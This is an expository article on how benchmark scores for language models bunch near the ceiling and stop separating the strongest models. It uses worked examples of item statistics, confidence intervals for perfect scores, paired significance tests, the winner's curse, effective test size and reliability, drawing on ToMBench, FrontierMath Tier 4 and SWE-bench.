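# Ceiling effects and item-response analysis in small language-model benchmarks

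## Short subtests, wrong options and ceilings

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers compare such programs. In most benchmarks, every model gets the same questions, a scoring rule counts the correct answers, and the developers publish a percentage. Once the strongest models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together at the top and no longer show which model is better, or by how much. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, met this problem in examinations long before researchers tested computers this way. Their main tool for it is item response theory, which they use to analyze each question separately instead of the total score.

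An item is one scored question or task. In a simple item from *T@MBENCH* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Mike wins a piano competition, his brother praises him, and the model has to choose whether Mike feels proud, guilty, ashamed or disappointed. "Proud" is the key, the answer that counts as correct. The other three options are foils, or distractors. The difficulty of a multiple-choice item depends heavily on its foils, because a model that can rule them all out can select the key without any evidence for it. A subtest is a group of items within a benchmark that gets its own score.

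### Why subtests are short

Items that strong models still get wrong are expensive to produce, because an expert has to write each one and work out the answer, and a second expert has to check it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. At such prices, test builders write few items. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, has 15 problems by the paper's count. A tool-use test from the software company LangChain has 20 questions, and MLE Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, has 75.

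Reporting by category further reduces the number of items behind each score. LiveBench, a benchmark that often replaces its questions, averages about 55 items per task. The CUAD contracts fall into 25 types, with about 20 contracts in each. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, began with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the whole benchmark's size when judging one part of it, because the parts do not sample the same thing.

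ToMBench, the benchmark that contains the piano item, shows the effect. It covers theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Its 2,860 questions are divided among 31 abilities, each with its own subtest. Nineteen subtests have between 20 and 42 questions, and six of those have exactly 20. Of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best averaged 75.3% across the benchmark's eight main tasks, against 85.4% for a group of graduate students. That average doesn't suggest a ceiling, but an average can hide some subtests with near-perfect scores and others with scores near zero. On a 20-question subtest about understanding that a person can have several desires at once, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered all 20 questions correctly in Chinese and 18 in English. The November version got 19 in Chinese and all 20 in English. Which version did better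 depended on the language, and the margin was only one or two questions. On another subtest, which has 30 questions, the June version answered only one correctly in English.

### A hard test that filled up

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd near the maximum and no longer show real differences between strong models. A benchmark is saturated when this effect prevents anyone from reliably telling its best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for saturation and reports that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated.

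Being hard at launch protects a benchmark from ceiling effects less than one might expect. In July 2025 Epoch AI extended FrontierMath with Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically spending some weeks on a problem in their own field. Two of the problems are public, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, scores are based on the other 48. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at the launch on 11 July at about 5%. A few days after the launch, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is three problems out of 48. Most other leading models scored zero, a floor effect that also prevented the tier from separating them. Epoch AI wrote on its sample problems page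 that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight distinct problems across both. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 18 (38%).

FrontierMath Tier 4 changed in June 2026, after OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected and Epoch AI commissioned an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones. Of the 43 that remain, two are public, so current scores are based on the other 41. When an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so the ceiling is below 100% even for a flawless solver.

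On the revised set, henry reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages correspond to 34, 37 and 40 problems out of 41. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds that model's score to 98% and describes the tier as saturated. Epoch AI agreed that month, when GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before. LLM Reference's *frontiermath tier4*, a tracker that draws on Epoch AI's data, lists a run of 29 September in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%. The launch scores and the September scores come from different versions of the test, but removing seven problems cannot explain a rise from three solved to 40. Three problems separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-6 Astra, and a model better than GPT-6.1 Sol could not score higher than it on this test.

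### Two statistics for a single item

Finding out which items still separate models requires their answers to individual items, not just their total scores. Testers have long used two simple statistics for this. An item's pass rate is the share of models that answer it correctly. Its item–rest correlation is the correlation, across models, between passing the item and the score on the other items. This runs from −1 to 1, and a clearly positive value means that models that pass the item also tend to do well on the others.

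Here is an invented table for five models and four items, where 1 stands for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Item–rest correlation | none | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.56 | |

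Without item 4, the five models score 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2, so the deviations are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. On item 4, the average is 0.2 and the deviations are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.2. Multiplying each model's two deviations and adding up the products gives −1.0. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the other items and 0.8 for item 4. Dividing −1.0 by the square root of 4 × 0.8, about 1.79, gives a correlation of −0.56.

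The calculation leaves the item out of the total score because an item always correlates with itself. This matters a great deal in a short test. Including item 3 in the total would raise its correlation from 0.41 to 0.87.

The correlation for item 1 is undefined because every model passes it. Item 4 has a worse problem, since only S, one of the weaker models, passes it, while P and Q, the strongest on the other items, both fail. S may have guessed correctly, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Suppose a check finds such an error, and the right answer to item 4 is the one only P chose. After rescoring, the correlation for item 4 becomes +0.56, and those for items 2 and 3 rise to 0.61 and 0.76 because the rest scores no longer include a faulty item. The correction also separates P and Q, which had been tied.

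A comparison set is the group of models that a test is used to tell apart. An item is uninformative for that set if every model in the set passes it or every model fails it. For all five models, only item 1 is uninformative. For P and Q alone, all four items are uninformative before the correction, which is why the two tie. Items 2 and 3 help rank all five models but don't help choose between the top two.

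So both statistics depend on who took the test. An item with a pass rate of 0.40 in this group might have a pass rate of 0.95 among newer models. Item response theory deals with this by estimating item properties and test-takers' abilities together, on one scale. It was first developed for testing people. The American psychometrician Frederic Lord laid much of the groundwork in 1952, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum extended the approach in 1968 to items that differ in discrimination and allow guessing. John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu brought it to language-processing systems in 2016 by building a scale from crowd workers' answers and placing a neural network on it.

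### What a high score can mean

A model may score near the maximum because it has mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not a bad thing in that case, since the task counts as solved if the benchmark was valid. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem that GPT-6 Astra was first to solve, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His account gives some support for the mastery explanation because it concerns how the model reached the answer, but it covers only one problem.

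The items may also be too easy to show the remaining differences between models. A model can pass every item on a test and still fail at similar but harder work, and two models with full marks can start to fail at very different levels of difficulty. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which had already solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems (97.6%), solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set built from open questions. The drop partly reflects a change of format, because the newer set also requires complete proofs that a computer can check, but there was clearly harder mathematics than Tier 4 tested.

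Or the answers may have leaked into the training data. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally–Anne test, a famous puzzle about a marble that someone moves while its owner is away, and both models reproduced the published version almost exactly. This is why ToMBench uses newly written stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave three Sally–Anne stories at each of two levels of complexity to five model set-ups, among them GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Nine of the ten scores were perfect. The researchers judged performance on this test "too high for any extra analysis" and noted that the puzzle's fame might explain it. On four newly written items with a twist, four of the five set-ups scored zero, and GPT-5 earned half marks on two of the items. Memorised stories would produce that contrast,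 but de Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the twists are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

The design of some tests allows a direct check for leakage. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 scored Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against leakage for that model, which scored 38% overall, but it does not rule out leakage for later models with scores near 100%.

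In each of these cases the useful evidence came from something other than the score: an author's reading of a solution, a harder test, a rewritten story, or a set of problems held back. Any of the three explanations could produce a score of 97.6%, and all three could be true at once, each for some of the items.

### A 20-item example

In a hypothetical subtest of 20 items, each item has four options, one correct (the key) and three wrong (the foils). The score is the number of correct answers, so a model guessing at random would average 5. Two strong models, A and B, both score 20.

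Luck is not a serious explanation, since blind guessing would produce a perfect paper about once in a trillion attempts. For the comparison set of A and B, all 20 items have a pass rate of 1.00, so none has an item–rest correlation and every one is uninformative. A may be far better than B at this kind of question, or exactly as good, and one of them may have seen the items in training. A model that answers all 20 items correctly could still get some further items of the same kind wrong, and a confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty.

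## What a near-perfect score on a few items can show

Error bars usually come from the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of items a model passed and n is the number of items. It estimates how much the score would typically vary if the test builders drew a new set of n items from the same pool. A 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The method works if, over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value, which is the share of the whole pool that the model would pass.

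A score of 15 out of 20 has a standard error of 0.097, so its interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94. Models A and B in the hypothetical subtest scored 20 out of 20. Because p is 1 for both, 1 − p and the standard error are zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Taken literally, 20 correct answers would prove that neither model could ever fail an item of this kind. A score of 19 gives an interval that extends to 1.05, above the maximum possible score of 1.

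### Intervals that work at 20 out of 20

The formula fails because it uses the observed share where it needs the true one. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true share. It includes a candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With 20 items, a candidate of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.067, so a perfect score is 1.5 standard errors away and the candidate is included. For 0.80 the distance is 2.2 standard errors, so that candidate is excluded. The lower limit for a perfect score on n items is n/(n + 1.96²), which for 20 items is 20/23.84, or 0.84.

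The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. A model that passes a share t of the pool gets 20 out of 20 with probability t²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives 0.83 as the lower end of the 95% interval.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each value was before the test. Under a uniform prior, every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the plausibility of a share t is proportional to t²⁰, and cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval from 0.84 to 0.999. The chance that the model passes one more item is then 21/22, or about 95%.

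| Score out of 20 | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.51 to 0.91 | 0.53 to 0.89 |

A perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in six. Even with a perfect score, a model would need 73 items for the lower end of its Wilson interval to reach 0.95.

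### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this process five times. They then measured each method's coverage, which is how often its interval contained the true accuracy.

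On small tests, the usual intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than stated. So did bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the model's own answers many times and measuring how much the score moves. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true accuracy more often than stated. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score.

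Those figures average over all accuracies, and the usual method does much worse near the top. If a model would pass 95% of the pool, it gets a perfect score on a 20-item test 36% of the time. The usual interval then has zero width at 100% and misses the true value. Across all possible scores, the usual interval contains the true value in only 64% of tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it in 92%, slightly under their stated level, and Clopper–Pearson in 98%. A tester who cares most about never overstating a high score has some reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson.

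The usual error bars fail in the same way on real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 2025 AIME exam and for the LangChain test, in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter. On both tests, some of the usual error bars had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

All these calculations assume that answers are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues gave each passage its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Every method that ignored the grouping, including Wilson and the simple Bayesian one, produced intervals that were too narrow. The standard correction, a clustered standard error, adds a term for answers that vary together, but its intervals were also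 too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each passage had the right coverage at all test sizes.

The clustered standard error is also zero for a perfect score, because it is calculated from the differences between each answer's score and the average, which are all zero. Grouping can still greatly increase the uncertainty. If the 20 items were four questions on each of five passages, and a model always got all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, there would be only five independent results, and the lower end of the Wilson interval would drop from 0.84 to 0.57.

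### Two models on the same items

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard items, so comparing them item by item is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. The standard tool is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version to compare that model with a Llama model. The test counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got such an item right. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one that occurred. By convention, a difference is significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

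When A has a perfect score, the two models can differ only on items that B misses. If B misses k items, the p-value is the chance that k coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Five misses give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so B has to miss at least six items to be significantly worse. On a 20-item benchmark, that means a score of 14 or lower. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximate form of the test with a correction for small counts, which also requires six misses.

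The required gap of six questions doesn't depend on the length of the test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions of an official American law-school admission test correctly. Another model would have to answer 71 or fewer correctly (92%) to be significantly worse. The other leading models scored between 92% and 99% across this test and a larger set of past questions, so only those at the bottom of that range could come close to a significant difference.

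If A misses one item that B passes, A must pass eight that B misses for the difference to be significant, which raises the required gap between their scores to seven. The three-problem gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 is far from significant, because the p-value is at least 0.25 whichever problems they missed.

A result short of significance is weak evidence that two models are equal, because a 20-item test often fails to detect large differences. Suppose model A passes every item and model B would fail 20% of the item pool. The test detects this difference only if B fails six or more of the 20 items, which happens about 20% of the time. If B would fail 30% of the pool, the test detects the difference 58% of the time.

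The exact test is also stricter than some alternatives. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find the best methods for benchmarks of 15 to 100 items. For pass-or-fail results, he recommends the Wilson interval for one model and the mid-p variant of McNemar's test for comparing two. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value for five misses to 0.031. By that standard, 15 out of 20 is significantly worse than a perfect score. He advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and his software prints no statistics below 15.

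A Bayesian comparison favours A more strongly. With uniform priors, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the probability that A is better than B is 76% if B scored 19, 88% if B scored 18 and 99% if B scored 15. These figures depend heavily on the uniform prior, which treats 30% accuracy as being as plausible for a leading model as 95%. A tester who expected the two models to be close would get lower probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, since all the non-Bayesian methods in their paired simulation fell short on small tests. Arawjo found that an interval devised by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than that method. For scores of 20 and 15, the Bonett and Price interval for A's advantage runs from 1 to 44 percentage points.

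These methods give different results for a gap of five items, but a gap of one or two is weak evidence of a real difference under all of them. Developers often announce new records by margins of one or two items.

### The luck of the winner

A model at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck. Each model's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the highest score favors models that were lucky. Suppose ten models would each pass 90% of the pool, and their results on a 20-item test are independent. Each model has a 12% chance of a perfect score, but there is a 73% chance that at least one gets it, and the top score is then 100% for a model whose true pass rate is 90%. In practice, models tend to fail the same items, so the effect is weaker.

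In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. In a two-model illustration, they gave the models true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on a 500-task test. On average, the winner scored 1.23 points above its true accuracy, and the worse model won 43% of the time. With a ten-point gap, the bias nearly disappeared because luck hardly ever decided the winner.

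To estimate the bias on a real leaderboard, they draw a random sample somewhat smaller than the full set of tasks and rank the models again. They record how much higher the sample's top model scores on the sample than on the full benchmark, average this difference over 5,000 samples, and scale it to the full number of tasks. The adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest, both for tests with only 50 tasks, were 3.86 points for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, with 81 models, and 3.07 points for an airline customer-service test, with seven models.

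On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered each score by 0.90 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined all 45 pairs of systems in the benchmark's top ten and found that in 39 of them the difference was either statistically uncertain or smaller than two points.

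Xu and colleagues checked their adjustment by splitting each benchmark in half at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.38 points on average, and the adjustment reduced the error to 0.73. The adjustment can overcorrect when one model is far ahead.

The method can miss the effect of luck on scores near the ceiling, a weakness that the paper's averages don't show. On a customer-service test for a telecom company, the leader scored 98.25% and the adjustment was only 0.18 points, perhaps partly because the leader was clearly ahead of the rest. But a model that passed every task also passes every task in every resample, so its score can never exceed the original and the method makes no adjustment for luck. The zero standard error has the same problem. A small adjustment to a near-perfect score is therefore poor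 evidence that luck played no part.

### Does a fixed test need an interval?

The intervals above treat the items as a random sample from a larger pool. One might object that no such pool exists, because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. Model A answered all 20 correctly, so on this view its score is 100% with no margin of error. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also treats the benchmark as the whole population. Its intervals cover the uncertainty that arises when a tester can ask only some of the questions, and that uncertainty disappears once the model has answered them all.

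The objection is correct for some purposes. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed set as the proper target for reporting a result on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. In Ye's extreme example, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, yet an interval calibrated for random draws from a pool would still be wide.

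In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so most of the variation came from differences between problems rather than from the models' inconsistency. An interval that pooled all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on those 99 problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new ones.

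Even on the fixed-test view, a single perfect run leaves some uncertainty, since many models choose their words partly at random and might fail an item on another attempt. A's chance of passing may differ from item to item. If its answers are independent of one another, its chance of a perfect score is the product of the 20 chances, which is at most their average raised to the 20th power. If that average were below 0.83, A would get a perfect score less than 2.5% of the time. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval therefore holds for the fixed test too, given that independence. This bound is far too cautious for a model that always gives the same answers, but one run is not enough to tell whether a model does so.

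*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People usually want to know the generalized accuracy, since hardly anyone chooses a model for its ability to answer 20 particular questions about desires. A developer who reports a perfect score as evidence that a model understands desires makes a claim about questions outside the test, so the interval from 0.84 to 1 applies.

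These intervals assume that items are drawn at random from a defined pool, which test builders seldom do. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website, and they call the larger population assumed in their calculation an idealisation. Test builders may also write several items to one pattern or leave out kinds of question that are hard to score, and some items may have leaked into the training data. The formulas don't account for these problems, so the real uncertainty about a model's performance on new questions is usually larger than the interval indicates.

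## How items stop separating the best models

As models improve, a test loses its ability to separate them, one item at a time. Models that used to fail an item start to pass it, and once they all do, the item is uninformative. It still counts for one of the 20 points on the example subtest, but removing it would lower every model's total by one and leave the differences between them unchanged.

Suppose that three older models, C, D and E, also take the subtest and score 17, 14 and 9, and that each model passes every item that a weaker one passes. All five models then pass the same nine items, and the other 11 items separate at least some of the models.

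### Effective size

The effective size of a test for a comparison set is the number of items that are informative for that set. The subtest has an effective size of 11 for all five models, 3 for A, B and C, and 0 for A and B alone.

By October 2026, SvelteBench, a test of code for the web framework Svelte, could no longer separate its top-scoring models. Its leaderboard listed 246 models, and 31 of them tied at 100.0%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available that autumn, ranked 71st with 93.3%, level with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to run on a personal computer. Most scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that six failed answers out of 90 put Opus 5.5 behind the leaders.

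*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced this measure of effective size in an audit of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problems in open-source software. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the audit used the published pass-or-fail results of 134 leaderboard entries from 2023 to 2025. The table's last column gives KR-20, an estimate of reliability.

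| Comparison set | Tasks all pass | Tasks all fail | Effective size | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 entries | 2 at most | 30 at least | 468 | 0.994 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 | 0.940 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 | 0.722 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 | 0.475 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 | |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 | |

The top ten entries all solve the same 285 tasks, which give each entry 57 percentage points. Their scores average 77.3%, so on average they solve about 62% of the 164 tasks that still separate them.

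Part of the decline down the table is arithmetic, because removing models can never raise the effective size. Comparing sets with equal numbers of models is fairer. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller test on which the top ten average 54.3%, 54% of the tasks separate those ten, against 33% on Verified. Liu and colleagues also took the ten best Verified entries of each year. The share of informative tasks was 6% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The low figure for 2023 was probably a floor effect, with nearly every entry failing nearly every task. They do not treat these changes as evidence of growing ability, because leaked solutions could have contributed.

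The top systems on SWE-bench Verified rarely solve very different tasks. If they did, many items would remain informative, even for systems with equal scores. For each pair of systems, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 systems with at least 370 solved tasks, the median share was 0.935, compared with the 0.774 expected if solved tasks were scattered at random.

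They take this as a sign that the leading systems have converged. However, the random baseline makes the overlap look more remarkable than it is, because it treats all tasks as equally hard. On any test that mixes easy and hard items, most models pass the easy ones, and the excess over the baseline was largest among the weakest systems. A common order of difficulty can explain much of the overlap even if the systems are not becoming more similar. In either case, the leaders would all pass or all fail most new tasks of the kind already in the test.

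### Reliability in a narrow group

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models and not noise. For items scored as pass or fail, the usual estimate is KR-20, the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by the psychologists Kuder and Richardson:

KR-20 = n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / V)

Here n is the number of items, pᵢ is the pass rate of item i, and V is the variance of the models' total scores. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of item i across models. If passing one item were unrelated to passing any other, these variances would add up to V and KR-20 would be zero. When the same models tend to pass many of the same items, the totals spread out, V grows and KR-20 approaches 1.

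The invented table of models P to T shows how much KR-20 depends on which models are compared. With the key to item 4 corrected, the totals are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so V is 1.36. The item variances add up to 0.64, and KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 0.64/1.36), or 0.71. For P, Q and R alone, V is 0.67 and the item variances add up to 0.44, so KR-20 drops to 0.44 even though the answers are the same. Psychometricians call this restriction of range. KR-20 drops because the real differences within the group shrink more than the noise does.

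On SWE-bench Verified, KR-20 is 0.994 across all 134 entries, which means that stable differences between entries produce about 166 times as much score variance as noise does. Among the top ten, KR-20 is only 0.475, and stable differences produce slightly less variance than noise. By convention, testers want a KR-20 of at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for research on groups. The top ten on SWE-bench Lite still reach 0.867, although that benchmark has only 299 tasks.

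The figure of 0.475 is rough because it rests on ten entries. It is probably also too low, because Liu and colleagues chose the ten by their scores on this same test. Choosing them this way makes the totals more alike than the systems' abilities are, and so makes V too small.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Liu and colleagues then ran exact McNemar tests on all 29 pairs of adjacent systems in the Verified top thirty. These tests use only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. None of the differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Adjacent systems had a median gap of one task in their totals and differed on a median of 61 tasks. With 61 such tasks, one system needs a lead of 17, or 3.4 percentage points, for a significant result. The top thirty spans only 8.8 points. The two leaders tied at 396 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed.

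Neighbours on a leaderboard are the hardest pairs to separate, and their scores are closer together on a long leaderboard. The top thirty on Lite span 21.1 points, yet none of their 29 neighbouring pairs was separable either. Pairs further apart can still differ significantly. Among all 435 pairs in the Verified top thirty, 194 did, though only 41 did after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their rule divides the top thirty into three tiers, or two with the correction.

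The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the Test split, which has 2,294 tasks. The 24 entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. This split has both more tasks and a much wider spread of scores, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes to the separation.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, at the current rates of disagreement, Verified would need about 26,000 tasks of the existing kind to separate a typical pair of neighbouring systems at the top of the ranking, even leaving out pairs that are exactly tied. The number depends on how one-sided the disagreements are. If two systems differed on 54 tasks in every 500 and the better one succeeded on 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

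Deleting the tasks on which the best models all get the same result doesn't help separate them. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty models on only the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the spread rose from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no model could be separated from its neighbour in the ranking. The paired test already ignored tasks on which two models had equal outcomes, so deleting tasks widened the spread without adding evidence.

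Even a significant gap between two entries would not show which model is better, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 tasks with one scaffold and 317 with another, a difference of 29.8 percentage points.

### Losing separation below the maximum

SWE-bench Verified is not a small test, and no entry in the audit scored above 79.2%. A test can therefore stop separating its leaders well before they reach 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when the top models are statistically alike but not near the test's ceiling, and saturation only when they are both alike and near the ceiling. A stagnant test may separate models again when a new kind of model appears, whereas scores at the ceiling cannot rise further.

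The distinction is hard to apply when the ceiling is unknown. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One task, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the review that February, so the test would have been close to saturated.

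That ceiling is not firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

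Liu and colleagues argue that defects are not the main reason tasks become uninformative. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. Their estimate was under 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all ten leaders solve, compared with 14% of the tasks that all ten fail. This is good evidence that the 285 shared successes are mostly easy tasks. It is weaker evidence about the 51 shared failures, since a task can be both hard and defective.

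### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks with one another, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They divide the gap between the two by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

The index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards zero as the gap grows relative to the noise. In an ordinary standard error, m would be n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n by default. They call √n an effective size too, although it does not measure how many items are informative.

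The saturation index depends heavily on the choice of m. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, a best score of 0.95 and a fifth-best of 0.93. With m = √400 = 20, the standard error is 0.075 and R is 0.27, which gives an index of 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues label an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation. With m = 400, the standard error is 0.017, R is 1.19 and the index is 0.24, which they would label "low". But a gap of 1.19 standard errors is not significant, so by this calculation the benchmark does not separate its first and fifth models even with the "low" label.

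Benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues use √n to keep the largest from dominating. Some discount for size is reasonable, because errors from wrong answer keys and leaked answers do not average out as a test grows, but there is no particular reason to use a square root. The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, so the index can be high even for a test that would separate the leading models in a paired comparison.

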